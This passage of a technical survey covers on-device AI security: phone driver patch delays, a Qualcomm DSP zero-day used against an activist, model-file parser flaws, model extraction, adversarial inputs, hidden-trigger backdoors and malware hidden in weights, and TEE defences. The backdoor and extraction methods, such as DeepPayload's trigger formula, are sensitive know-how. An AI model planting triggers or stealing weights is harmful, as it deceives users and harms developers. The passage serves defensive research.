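| Realme | 16 | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| OnePlus | 9 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Oppo | 7 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Vivo | 7 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Asus | 6 | 75.0% | 100.0% |

Only Samsung and Xiaomi can be compared fairly. The other makers had few devices in the study, and some published only old firmware, which the researchers could not test for newer flaws.

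Samsung's lead over Xiaomi also shrinks when phones without any of the tested drivers are excluded, because many Samsung phones lacked the hardware those drivers control. Among the remaining phones, 74.1% of Samsung's and 79.5% of Xiaomi's had a known flaw. Across all devices from the two makers, though, 49% of Xiaomi's had three or more flaws, compared with 29.5% of Samsung's.

Xiaomi rarely added missing driver fixes to phones already on sale. The fixed driver more often arrived with a new model. Maar and colleagues saw the same pattern at Samsung, but to a lesser extent.

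### How late the driver fixes were

Maar and colleagues measured each patch delay from the date of the fix in the public source code to the date of the last firmware that still lacked the fix. The true delays are probably longer, because the researchers didn't have every firmware version. For use-after-free flaws, the average was at least four months at Samsung and nearly seven at Xiaomi. The longest delay for any flaw was 830 days.

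These delays are much longer than the 24 to 63 days that Acar and colleagues found for Samsung. That study relied on patch dates, while Maar and colleagues checked whether the driver contained the fix. A phone can therefore receive its updates on time and still have a driver that is months behind.

Patches took longer to reach phones with MediaTek chips than phones with Qualcomm chips. The average delay for use-after-free flaws was at least 8.5 months for MediaTek and 4.6 months for Qualcomm. For flaws that leak information, it was about 2 years for MediaTek and 8 months for Qualcomm. The comparison is a little uneven because it compares Qualcomm's DSP driver with MediaTek's image-decoding and graphics drivers. It also leaves out Samsung's Exynos chips, whose driver code is not public.

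When the researchers reported their results, Samsung began patching the affected devices. Google replied that the issues were outside what it enforces and referred the researchers to the device makers.

### What the study shows about AI hardware

All 21 tested flaws were in the DSP, image-decoding and graphics drivers, so the 59.1% is not an estimate of how many phones have a flawed NPU driver. Maar and colleagues found three flaws in MediaTek's AI coprocessor driver but did not check which phones had the fixes. They found no public code for Samsung's NPU driver, so they could not search it for flaws.

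The researchers tested the DSP driver most thoroughly, and those results are the most relevant to AI features because AI software on Qualcomm phones uses that driver. They took versions of the driver from 13 Samsung, Xiaomi and Asus phones with the same Qualcomm chip, installed them one at a time on a Galaxy S23 and tried to trigger five known flaws. Of the Samsung versions tested, the October 2024 driver was the first with all five fixes. The newest drivers from six Xiaomi and two Asus phones still had at least two of the flaws. The same test programs worked on drivers from different phone makers, so an attacker may be able to reuse one exploit across several brands.

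The share of phones that someone could actually take over in December 2024 may have been lower than 59.1%. Triggering a flaw is easier than taking over a phone, the researchers did not build a complete attack, and other defences might block some of these flaws. But the share could also easily have been higher, because the study left out GPU flaws, 29 of its own 50 flaws and any flaws still undiscovered.

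### An attack through Qualcomm's DSP driver

On 17 December 2023, Serbian police stopped an environmental activist and ordered him to hand over the PIN of his Xiaomi phone. Amnesty International later examined the phone and found that the authorities had used a data extraction tool from the Israeli company Cellebrite. Even with the PIN, such a tool needs an exploit to read the protected data of apps like WhatsApp and Signal. The exploit gave the tool that access but also caused several kernel crashes, which, judging by the crash logs, involved the DSP driver.

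Google's researchers received the logs but not the exploit. Jenkins (2024), of Project Zero, could not identify the flaw from the logs, so he and Horn searched the whole driver. They found six flaws in less than three months. One of them, CVE-2024-43047, matched the crashes. It was a use-after-free flaw, which let the driver release memory that another request was still using. Jenkins could not prove that the police had used this exact flaw, but Google considered the evidence strong enough to class it as exploited.

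TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero day vulnerability under attack* gives the dates when the flaw was reported to Qualcomm and when the company notified its customers. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-43047* records the US government's response, and SecurityWeek reported which Android patch level contains the fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2023 | The authorities use the exploit on the activist's phone |
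| 29 July 2024 | Project Zero and Amnesty report the flaw to Qualcomm |
| 2 September 2024 | Qualcomm begins to notify its customers |
| October 2024 | Qualcomm publishes its bulletin |
| 8 October 2024 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited and sets a deadline of 29 October for action |
| 5 November 2024 | Date of the first Android patch level that requires the fix |

The fix reached an Android patch level 99 days after the researchers' report. It was part of November's complete patch level, so a phone on that month's partial level could still lack it. In its October bulletin, Qualcomm said device makers already had the patch and strongly recommended that they deploy it, according to Security Affairs' *Qualcomm fixed a zero-day exploited limited, targeted attacks*.

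The activist's phone had the March 2023 patch level and was nine months behind, but a fully updated phone would also have been vulnerable because nobody had written a fix yet. Prompt updates could protect against this flaw only from autumn 2024. By then the flaw was public, and Amnesty International's *Serbia* put the number of affected devices in the millions.

Cellebrite told Amnesty that it licenses its products only for lawful use and was investigating the allegations. The authorities had the phone, but exploiting this type of flaw doesn't always require physical access. According to Jenkins, an ordinary app on some devices can get limited access to the driver through a system service.

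The driver had been attacked before. Zero Day Engineering analysed the patch for an earlier DSP flaw that Google had reported as exploited in October 2023. Qualcomm missed the usual 90-day deadline for two of the six flaws that Project Zero found, and one remained unfixed 145 days after the report.

### How a model file can corrupt memory

Formats such as .gguf and .tflite store data, but a malicious file in one of these formats can still corrupt the runtime's memory. To load a model, the runtime reads the number of tensors in the file and the size, number format and starting position of each one. If it uses these values without checking them properly, the corruption can happen before the model has processed any input.

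Many of these flaws are integer overflows. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and a result that doesn't fit wraps around to a smaller one. A one-byte number, for example, can only go up to 255. A tensor of 16 by 17 values has 272 entries, but a one-byte calculation gives:

16 × 17 = 272, and 272 − 256 = 16

A runtime with this flaw would reserve space for 16 entries but could then write 272, and the extra 256 would overwrite whatever came next in memory. Real runtimes use much larger numbers, usually 64 bits, so an attacker has to specify extremely large tensors, which a careful parser (the code that reads the file) rejects.

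The parser in llama.cpp has had several flaws of this kind. In July 2025, its developers fixed an overflow that, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), could make the program read or write outside its reserved memory. The fix missed some of the affected code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), a malicious file could still make the same function reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it.

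Another llama.cpp flaw, made public in March 2026, caused the program to miscalculate a tensor's size. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) gives an example in which the program calculates 4 MB when the true size is in exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The error gets past the memory checks and could let an attacker run their own code.

Researchers found that a malicious model could make LiteRT, then called TensorFlow Lite, write outside an array and damage the records it used to manage its memory. The developers fixed this in TensorFlow 2.8.0 and three older versions, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3148*.

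Runtimes can use different code to read the same file format. Arm NN, Arm's runtime, accepts .tflite files, as LiteRT does. Vulners' *CVE-2026-42627* describes an overflow in Arm NN that lets a malicious .tflite file make the program read past the end of its memory. The flaw is in Arm NN's code, so the same file may be harmless on a device that uses LiteRT.

Attackers can also target inference runtimes without using a model file. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) described a flaw in how llama.cpp restores saved sessions. It is rated critical, but an attacker first needs write access to the folder where llama.cpp keeps those sessions. NVD's *CVE-2026-43622* (2026) describes a memory error in the code that connects llama.cpp to Android apps.

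In May 2026, an AI agent from Nous Research found six possible flaws in llama.cpp's file-reading code, according to Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026). The findings went public the same day, so the developers had no time to prepare fixes. The severity ratings came from the same automated audit, so they deserve some caution.

### Which apps are at risk from a malicious model

The skin app is fairly safe from malicious model files if it loads only the model in its own package. Android checks the developer's signature when it installs the package, and an attacker who could replace the package could change the app's code anyway. The risk is much higher for programs that open models from strangers, such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people download .gguf files from public collections and run them on their own computers. An app that downloads new models after installation is also at risk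 if it doesn't check where they came from.

On a phone, a successful attack on the runtime normally stays inside the app. The attacker could read the app's photos and use any permission the owner has granted it, such as camera access, but could not read other apps' private files. Maar and colleagues assumed an attacker with this level of access, who can already run code in an ordinary app. If the phone also has one of the driver flaws they found, a malicious model could be the first step towards control of the whole device.

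Repairing the parser does nothing about malicious behaviour stored in a model's weights, because a file with such weights can be perfectly well formed.

### Bundled and shared runtimes

If an app bundles its runtime, as the skin app does with LiteRT, users get runtime fixes through app updates. Apps that use llama.cpp generally bundle it. A shared runtime belongs to the system or a system service, and many apps use the same copy. For example, Google offers LiteRT through its Play services, and Windows includes a shared ONNX Runtime.

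A fix has to go through more steps when the runtime is bundled with an app. The llama.cpp developers write the fix, but many apps get the code through a separate package that adapts it for Android or for a particular programming language. The package's maintainer has to adopt the new version, the app's developer has to test and release an update, and the user has to install it. In an abandoned app, a flaw can remain for as long as the app stays on the phone.

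Suppose that a phone has five apps with their own copies of a flawed runtime, and that each has an 80% chance of getting the fix within a month. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five are safe by then is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Two out of three such phones would still have at least one vulnerable app. With a shared runtime, one update would protect all five apps.

Developers also have to keep updating. The llama.cpp project releases numbered builds frequently. Build 7824 fixed the tensor-size flaw, but an app needed build 8146 to fix the parser flaw and a build later than 9058 to fix the saved-session flaw. Each update brings unrelated changes that developers have to test, and those who update twice a year will often be missing security fixes.

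Developers have less control over a shared runtime than over one bundled with their app. An update can slightly change a model's results, for example by sending an operation to a different processor. This hardly matters for most apps, but a medical app's developer may have tested its accuracy with one particular version. The developer can repeat those tests before releasing a new bundled runtime, but an update to a shared runtime may reach users before the tests are repeated. The app may also have to wait for the shared runtime to get features that a newer bundled version already has.

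A bad update to a shared runtime can break every app that uses it on the same day, and one exploit may work against all of them. Releasing updates to a small share of devices first limits the damage from a bad update but delays security fixes for the rest.

The consequences of a flaw depend on how the system shares the runtime. If each app loads the shared code into its own process, a malicious model compromises only that app. If a central service runs models for many apps, the model compromises the service, which may handle several apps' data and have more permissions. A central service therefore needs stronger isolation than an ordinary app.

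A shared runtime seems the better default for apps that open models from outside, because fast patching matters most when anyone can supply a malicious file. A bundled copy is easier to justify for an app like the skin app, which loads only its own model and needs predictable results. A developer who has to bundle a runtime and also accept outside files can run it in what Android calls an isolated process, which has no permissions of its own. Such a process also cannot open the GPU driver, which would make it much harder for a malicious model to reach the kernel, but the model would run more slowly on the main processor.

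## Extracting and altering models stored on devices

A phone's owner can often read an app's model without exploiting the kind of driver flaw a malicious app would need. Most research on attacks by owners covers small image models in Android apps. Attackers can copy many of these models and use the copies to find inputs that cause errors in the originals. They can also alter a model so that it gives wrong answers when they choose.

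### Three routes to a stored model

The easiest way to find a model is to unpack the app and search for file names ending in .tflite or .pb, but this misses many models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 100 apps by hand and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention. The paper's search tool, ModelXRay, therefore also checked folder names and whether the app contained a runtime.

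ModelXRay recognised encrypted models by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a file's bytes are. Good encryption makes data look random, so encrypted models scored close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted ones typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

Some developers convert the model into program code, which leaves no separate file to find. This makes extraction harder, but Huang and colleagues describe a tool called REDLC that rebuilds trainable models from some compiled programs.

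The second route is to read the model from memory after the app has decrypted it. Encrypting the stored file doesn't prevent this, because the runtime needs the decrypted weights to run the model. The phone's owner can copy them without finding the key, using a tool such as Frida, which inserts code into running programs.

Sun and colleagues built a second tool, ModelXtractor, to extract models from apps' memory automatically. It usually waited until an app was about to release a large block of memory, because by then the model was complete and decrypted. One loan app had encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again. ModelXtractor still recovered them because the app itself removed every layer.

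Some mathematical methods can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. They would prevent this attack, but in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) call them far from practical because they slow the model down so much.

The third route is to infer the model from the physical traces left by running it, known as side channels. In one attack that Huang and colleagues describe, researchers recorded a device's power use while it ran known models and trained a classifier on the recordings. The classifier could then guess the structure of an unknown model from the device's power use alone.

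Another attack uses the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. The attacker fills the cache with their own data, lets the model run, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the model used, and the pattern reveals the type and size of its layers.

Many side-channel attacks recover only the model's structure, so the attacker still has to train new weights. These attacks also require a power monitor attached to the device or a program running alongside the model. Few attackers would go to this trouble if they could read the model from memory, so side channels matter mostly for models that attackers can't extract by the other two routes.

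### Using a model without extracting it

An attacker who only wants the model's answers may not need the model file. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that finds the functions an app uses to pass data to its model. The tool then runs the app and calls those functions with inputs the attacker chooses. The app itself checks the licence, decrypts the model and returns the answer.

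The tool worked on 1,250 (83%) of 1,511 popular Google Play apps, in versions from September 2021. Of these apps, 821 stored their models in custom formats, which make a copied file hard to understand, but the tool still worked on 88% of them. Ren and colleagues point out that an attacker could run such an app on a server and offer its model as an online service.

### How many models researchers could extract

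Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found models in 1,468 of them, and 602 of those apps, or 41%, did not encrypt their models. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26% of apps with models used it, compared with 66% in the largest Chinese sample. One likely reason is that many Chinese apps used face recognition software from specialist companies such as SenseTime, which sell their models and offer encryption with them.

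The team then tried to read encrypted models from memory in 82 apps. They got the AI feature to run in 29 and recovered models from 18 of those. The paper gives this as 66%, although 18 of 29 is 62%. Most of the other apps would not install, would not work with Frida, or required something like a local bank account before the feature would start.

Those 18 models put many more apps at risk, because suppliers had sold the same models to many developers. Sun and colleagues found them in 347 apps, or 43% of all the apps with encrypted models.

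Nayan and colleagues repeated several published attacks on newer apps. They collected about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. Using ModelXRay, they could extract 49% of all the models and 34% of the distinct ones directly from the packages, and the share rose over the four years. The figure for distinct models is lower because the most widely reused models were more often unprotected. Some of these are probably free models that anyone can download, so not every unprotected file is a loss to its owner.

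The other attacks did much worse. Nayan and colleagues tried ModelXtractor on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable model. They reproduced the published results of DeepSniffer, a side-channel tool, but it failed on models from real apps. They could not run DeepSteal, another side-channel tool, on real models because it supported only four outdated types of hardware.

Ten models are too few to show that encryption works. The attempts failed largely for practical reasons, such as apps that demanded a phone number from a particular country. A competitor who wants one particular model could get a suitable phone number and spend weeks extracting it. But the results suggest that an attacker can collect unencrypted models by the thousand, while memory extraction takes manual work for each app. Encryption is therefore worth having, especially as decrypting a 1 MB model took only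 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6.

### Generative models

Much less is known about the language models added to phones since these studies. Huang and colleagues note that research on mobile AI security has mostly covered image classification. The models Sun and colleagues recovered were at most 20 MB, whereas a language model for phones can take up several gigabytes.

Some of the differences should make extraction harder. Gemini Nano belongs to a system service, so unpacking an app that uses it does not reveal the model. The device's owner would normally have to get past Android's file protections to reach it. Reading a large model from memory is also harder when the device loads only parts of it at a time, as with Apple's larger model, though an attacker could still collect the parts over several runs.

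Many companies adapt a public language model instead of training their own, so their private weights stay close to weights that anyone can download. Huang and colleagues describe an attack called ArrowMatch that exploits this similarity against systems that scramble a model's private weights before sending them to the GPU. The attacker can compare the direction of each scrambled group of weights with the groups in the public model, work out each group's original position, and recover the private weights.

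An attacker who copies a language model can also test hostile prompts on it in private, as often as they like, before using one on somebody else's phone.

### What a stolen model allows

Stealing a model saves the cost of buying or developing it. Sun and colleagues reported that the Chinese company Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year to license its models for offline use. They estimated that developing a comparable model would cost about $770,000, nearly all of it a year's salary for five engineers.

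Companies appear to have misused models in this way. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same model licence, and 12 companies shared one of the licences. Some of these companies may have had an agreement with each other, but developers often left the licence file unprotected in the app package, where anyone could copy it.

A thief who copies a model file may still need to know what size of picture the model expects, how to scale the colours and what each output means before they can use it. That information is often in the app's code instead of the model file.

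The second use of a stolen model is to build deceptive inputs, usually called adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes that make the model give a wrong answer. With the weights, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the model's error. A simple method then changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error:

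x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original photo, x′ is the altered one, L is the model's error and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. If ε is 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel with a value of 120 becomes either 104 or 136. Each change is small, but thousands of them together can change the model's output from "melanoma" to "harmless".

### From a stolen model to a deceptive input

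In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested how well such attacks worked on models that developers had shipped. They searched 62,583 apps and found 245 distinct models. They assumed an attacker who could take apart a copy of the app on their own phone but could only send inputs to the victim's copy.

Standard attacks worked directly on 16 of the 245 models (6.53%). Most of the others needed preparation first, such as scaling the images the way the app does. Deng and colleagues wrote a tool that reads the app's code to find out what input the model takes and what its outputs mean. For encrypted models, the tool tried to copy the decrypted version from memory. If that failed, it sent images through the app and learned from the outputs. With this method, the attacks worked on 116 models (47.35%).

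| How the attacker could reach the model | Models | Models fooled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, ready to attack | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| Unprotected, but needed the right input format | 156 | 80 | 51% |
| Encrypted, copied from memory | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Encrypted, reached only through the app | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| In a private format, reached only through the app | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The attacks fooled 54% of the unprotected models and 29% of the protected ones. Protection may have helped, but the protected models could also have differed in other ways. A model counted as fooled if any of nine attack methods made it give a wrong answer, which is easier than making it give one particular answer. Quantized models were somewhat harder to fool, with success rates about 5 to 10 percentage points lower when the attacker could make only very small changes.

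Some of the affected models were widely used. One filter for adult content was in 19 social and video apps, and the researchers got it to misclassify a photo of a dog.

Tools have improved since then. Runtimes such as LiteRT can run a model but cannot calculate its gradients, so attackers often trained a substitute and hoped that inputs which fooled it would also fool the original. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou et al., 2024) describes a way to convert the stored file back into a form that supports gradients, which worked on 92.6% of 244 LiteRT models. Attacks on the converted models had a success rate of 89%, compared with 10% for attacks that used a substitute, and the changes to the input were a hundred times smaller. These figures aren't directly comparable with Deng and colleagues' 47%, which is a percentage of models, but they suggest that the earlier study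 understates what an attacker can do now.

A later tool, TIM, rebuilds both the model and the app's code for preparing inputs. It found possible weaknesses of this kind in 47% of the commercial apps tested, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026).

A developer can also undo the protection on one platform by shipping a similar model on another. Apple's Core ML gives outsiders less access to a model's weights than LiteRT does. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) got around this by studying the Android versions of the same apps. They used what they learned to fool all ten Core ML models they attacked, with an average success rate of 75%. If the skin app's model were well protected on iPhones but unprotected on Android, an attacker could prepare deceptive photos on Android and try them on iPhones.

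### The chance that at least one variant leaks

A developer who supports many devices has many copies to protect. Suppose that a model has 30 variants for different hardware, and that each has an independent 2% chance of leaking while the product is on sale. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

Leaking one of the 30 files may be enough to expose the model, because they are all versions of it. Someone who gets the 4-bit variant for an old phone has most of what the developer paid to build.

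The variants probably don't all have the same chance of leaking. If 29 of them each have a 1% chance, there is a 25% chance that at least one will leak. Adding one variant with a 30% chance, perhaps for a phone that no longer gets updates, raises that chance to 48%.

They are also unlikely to be independent. Variants for different chips often use the same runtime and the same decryption code, and one flaw in that code exposes them all. If the 30 variants form three groups of ten, and each group has a single 2% chance of leaking as a whole, the result is very different:

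1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

The chance of a leak falls from 45% to 6%, but each leak exposes ten variants. A flaw that exposes many models is also more attractive to attackers, so 2% may be too low an estimate for a whole group. Sharing can be extensive, and Sun and colleagues found 18 models shared among 347 apps.

A developer who discovers a leak can fix the flaw, change the encryption key and release a new model. This protects the new model, but the thief can still use the old one or pass it to others. Patching a driver flaw after someone has used it to copy a model therefore still helps the phone's owner, but it does not protect the copied model. The old copy may also help the thief attack the new model if the new one is only a slightly retrained version. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that fooled 38 of 53 Android apps using public models that were only similar to the ones in the apps.

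### Hidden triggers

An attacker who can replace a model file can substitute a version that misbehaves only under conditions the attacker chooses. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do this without retraining the model or using its original training data.

An attacker first unpacks the model file into its graph of operations, then adds a second branch that runs from the input to the output. This branch contains a small detector trained beforehand to recognise an object such as a red warning sign. The attacker then repacks the graph and puts the file back in the app.

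Model formats generally don't include an ordinary "if" statement, so Li and colleagues built one out of arithmetic:

output = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × original answer

The value of m is 1 if the detector detects the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the trigger is a certain sticker next to the mole, the skin app's original model gives the mole a 90% chance of being melanoma, and the attacker's fixed answer is 1%. If the sticker is in the photo, m is 1 and the user sees 1%. Otherwise, m is 0 and the user sees 90%.

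Li and colleagues tested the trigger on pictures from 30 people, and it worked 93.5% of the time. The extra branch took less than 2 milliseconds and reduced accuracy on normal pictures by at most 1.4%, so a user would be unlikely to notice it. Of 116 Google Play apps with models, 54 had a model that the researchers could easily replace. Some of these apps recognised faces for logins or detected traffic signs.

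Anyone who compares the altered file with the original can easily spot the extra branch. TYPHON, an attack that Huang and colleagues describe, keeps the model's structure and changes only some of the weights. It builds a writable copy of the model, calculates the harmful weights without any training, and writes them into the file. The altered model can perform badly in general or respond to a trigger, while giving normal answers to the inputs the attacker wants to leave unaffected. Finding the right weights is hard because there are so many, and changing one can affect answers to other inputs.

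Some attacks are designed to waste power instead of changing a model's answers. Many accelerators save energy by skipping calculations with zeros. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can produce a model with fewer zeros, which still gives correct answers but drains the battery faster. Huang and colleagues note that this has little effect on chips that don't skip zeros, so whether a given model file is harmful could depend on the phone.

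### Malware inside the weights

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. In *MalModel*, Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid malicious programs in the weights of models from Android apps. Each weight in these models took up four bytes. The first byte largely determines how big the number is, and the last ones hold its finer digits, so changing the last one to three bytes often makes little difference to the model's answers. A model with one million such weights can hold up to 3 MB of hidden data.

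In one test, Hua and colleagues put 2.09 MB of malware into a 4.73 MB model. The model's accuracy fell by 0.4% and each answer took 11 milliseconds longer. A trigger branch based on DeepPayload controlled when the malware activated, and the malware could read text messages and take screenshots. No antivirus engine on the VirusTotal website flagged the altered apps.

The method worked on 24 (41%) of 58 Google Play apps with local models. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the same share in the journal version.

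The attacker also has to add code to the app's runtime that collects the hidden bytes, reassembles the malware and starts it, because the weights can't run it by themselves. Somebody who can add that code could put the malware straight into the app, so the main benefit of hiding it in the model is that virus scanners don't check there. An 8-bit model would have much less room for hidden data, since each weight has only one byte and no spare digits to overwrite.

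### Getting an altered model onto a victim's device

All these attacks are fairly easy on the attacker's own phone, but Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't make them practical against other people. They call getting the altered app onto a victim's phone "impracticable and detectable" once the real app is in use. Because of Android's signature check, the victim would have to install the altered app as if it were new, probably from outside the official store.

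The objection is convincing in the case of someone who downloads the skin app from Google Play and keeps it up to date. Researchers could alter the models in 54 apps in the DeepPayload study and 24 in the MalModel study, but these counts provide little evidence of how often criminals do so.

Protection against altered models is weaker for apps that download their models separately. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained a runtime but no model, so they must have fetched one later. If such an app doesn't check where the file came from, an attacker who breaks into the server could send an altered model to every user without changing the app. Breaking into a model supplier could have a similar effect, because many apps can use the same model. The most widely shared model in the study, which checks whether a camera is seeing a live person, was in 81 apps.

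An attacker who has taken over the whole phone through a driver flaw could replace the model too, but would rarely need to.

Sometimes the attacker is the phone's owner, who doesn't need to get an altered model onto anyone else's device. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps with local models, many of which compare the applicant's face with an identity card. A fraudster could install the app on their own phone and replace the face recognition model with one that accepts any face. The victim would be the lender or the person whose identity the fraudster used. A lender can reduce this risk by repeating the check on its own servers, but this gives up some of the privacy and speed of checking on the phone.

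### Integrity checks when a model loads

An app can detect an altered model by checking the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The developer calculates the hash and stores it in the app. The app calculates it again when loading the model and stops if the two don't match. Few developers seem to have done this. Deng and colleagues found 960 copies of models in apps but identified only three cases of integrity checks.

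Hua, Li and Wang, in *MMGuard*, built a tool that automatically adds such protection to both the app and its model. The app checks the model's hash when it starts, and an altered model fails this check. The tool also changes some of the model's layers so that they give correct results only with a secret key, which the app derives partly from its developer's signature. A copied model therefore gives useless answers in any other app.

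Huang and colleagues report that MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps. Most of the failures involved models or operations that it didn't support. MMGuard made loading 50% to 69% slower, adding 449 milliseconds on average. This delay matters little for an app that loads one model and then runs for several minutes, but it matters more for an app that has to respond as soon as somebody opens it.

This protection is vulnerable because the check, the key and the code that restores the weights are all on the phone. An owner who controls the app can remove the hash check. This changes the app's signature, which should produce the wrong key, but the owner can intercept the request for the signature and return the original one. To copy the model, the owner can leave the app unchanged, let it restore the correct weights and read them from memory.

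MMGuard is more useful against someone who can replace the model file but not the app's code, such as an attacker who has broken into a download server. A developer could also defend against this attack by signing each model and having the app verify the signature, without changing the model's layers. Stopping the phone's owner from copying the model requires keeping the weights somewhere the owner can't read them, such as isolated hardware. A watermark can only help prove afterwards that a copy was stolen.

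## Protecting models with isolated hardware, obfuscation and watermarks

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep a model's weights where the phone's owner can't read them. But chip designers built TEEs for small jobs such as checking fingerprints, and most of the research is about getting a large model to work with a small protected space. Developers who can't use a TEE can use software obfuscation to make the model harder to read, or add a watermark that helps them recognise a stolen copy.

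### How a TEE runs a model

Most phones have a TEE based on Arm's TrustZone, which lets the processor switch between a normal mode and a secure mode. Android and its apps run in normal mode, and a small separate operating system runs in secure mode. A memory controller keeps normal-mode software out of secure memory, so even an attacker who controls the Android kernel can't read it.

If the skin cancer app could run its classifier in TrustZone, the process would look roughly like this:

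1. The app hands the photo to the TEE, and the processor switches to secure mode.
2. The TEE asks Android for a block of memory, and Android copies the encrypted model file into it.
3. The TEE closes the block to Android, decrypts the weights with a key that only the TEE can unlock, and checks that nobody has altered the file.
4. The TEE runs the model and returns only the diagnosis.
5. The TEE erases the weights before it gives the memory back.

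The device's owner can still submit thousands of photos, record the model's answers and train a copy on them. Researchers call this a black-box attack. It is slower than copying the weights and usually produces a worse model, so they generally treat limiting an attacker to this method as the best protection a TEE can offer, and compare other designs with that standard.

### The whole model inside the TEE

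*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs an entire language model in TrustZone. One of the test models, Llama 3 8B, takes up about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, while even the best-equipped phones have about 24 GB of memory. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps, so the TEE has to borrow memory for each request.

Borrowing memory takes time because TrustZone can protect only a few regions, and each must be one unbroken block. Android must first move other programs' data out of the way, which took up to 4.2 seconds in the tests. Starting the runtime took 2.3 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Together with reading the file, these steps delayed the model's start by 11.6 seconds in a simple version of the system. That version then took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt because it could use only the CPU.

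TZ-LLM reduces the first delay by running the model's first layers in the TEE while it loads and decrypts the later ones. This is possible because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. If there is enough memory, TZ-LLM also keeps the early layers loaded between requests.

Reducing the second delay requires the NPU, which Android normally controls. The ordinary driver for the test board's NPU relies on about 60,000 lines of code, and putting all of it in the TEE could introduce many flaws. TZ-LLM adds only about 1,000 lines to the TEE and leaves scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver. Before each protected job, the TEE blocks Android from the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and then lets the NPU read the protected memory. If it opened the memory first, a malicious job already running could copy the weights.

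Across four models and three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage. It then generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These slowdowns are small for a system that protects the whole model. However, TZ-LLM took several times as long to start answering short prompts as an unprotected system that keeps the model in memory all the time.

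The researchers tested TZ-LLM on a Rockchip development board rather than a commercial phone. They think the design would also work on Qualcomm chips. It is a poor fit for models that activate only some of their parts for each request, because it still loads all of them.

Virtual machines can also protect the whole model. ASGARD, a research system presented in 2025, runs the model in an isolated virtual machine and gives that machine direct access to the chip's AI accelerator. It works on existing Arm chips and adds almost no running time, according to the summary republished by Security Boulevard (2026).

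### Only the sensitive parts inside

Many embedded devices have far less protected memory than TZ-LLM needs. The two boards that Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used in *TensorShield* had 64 MB and 32 MB of protected memory, even after the researchers enlarged it. A developer can save space by protecting only part of the model and running the rest normally, but has to know which part needs protection.

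Earlier systems protected only the first layers, the last layers or the largest weights. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five such approaches against an attacker who also had a public model of the same type. The attacker replaced the protected parts with public weights and briefly trained the resulting model. The copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those from a black-box attack. With no protection, they were 4.57 times as accurate, so some of these systems gave practically no protection against this attack.

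TensorShield scores each tensor by how much it contributes to the model's performance and how far its behaviour has moved from the public model's. A tensor that is nearly the same in both models isn't worth protecting, since the attacker already has it. For one image classifier, protecting about 8% of the weights worked almost as well as protecting all of them. An older system that protected the last layers covered more than 85% of the weights in the same model and still failed.

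On the larger board, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE, and up to 16.9 times faster. One classifier took 0.86 seconds per image instead of 3.82. The attacker's copies were only about 3% more accurate than under full protection. All the test models were image classifiers. Some of the protected tensors ran outside the TEE in disguised form, so part of TensorShield's security depends on how good the disguise is.

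TEESlice separates the private weights before training, so it doesn't have to find them afterward. The developer takes a public model, leaves its weights unchanged, and trains small additional pieces on private data. The public part runs on the GPU, where an attacker can learn nothing new from it, and the private pieces run in the TEE. This gave the same protection as running the whole model in the TEE, with about a tenth of the computation.

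However, the developer has to train the model this way from the start. For language models, TEESlice uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that many companies train anyway. Even adapters can be slow in a TEE, because data has to move between the TEE and the GPU at many points in the model. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore protects only the adapters that would help a thief most, which brings back the problem of choosing the right parts to protect.

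TEESlice still seems the most convincing of the partial designs because its security doesn't depend on a score that predicts what an attacker will find useful.

### Disguised weights on a fast chip

The third design keeps only light work in the TEE. It disguises the weights before sending them to the GPU or NPU for the heavy multiplication, so neither chip receives the real weights, and it corrects the results afterwards.

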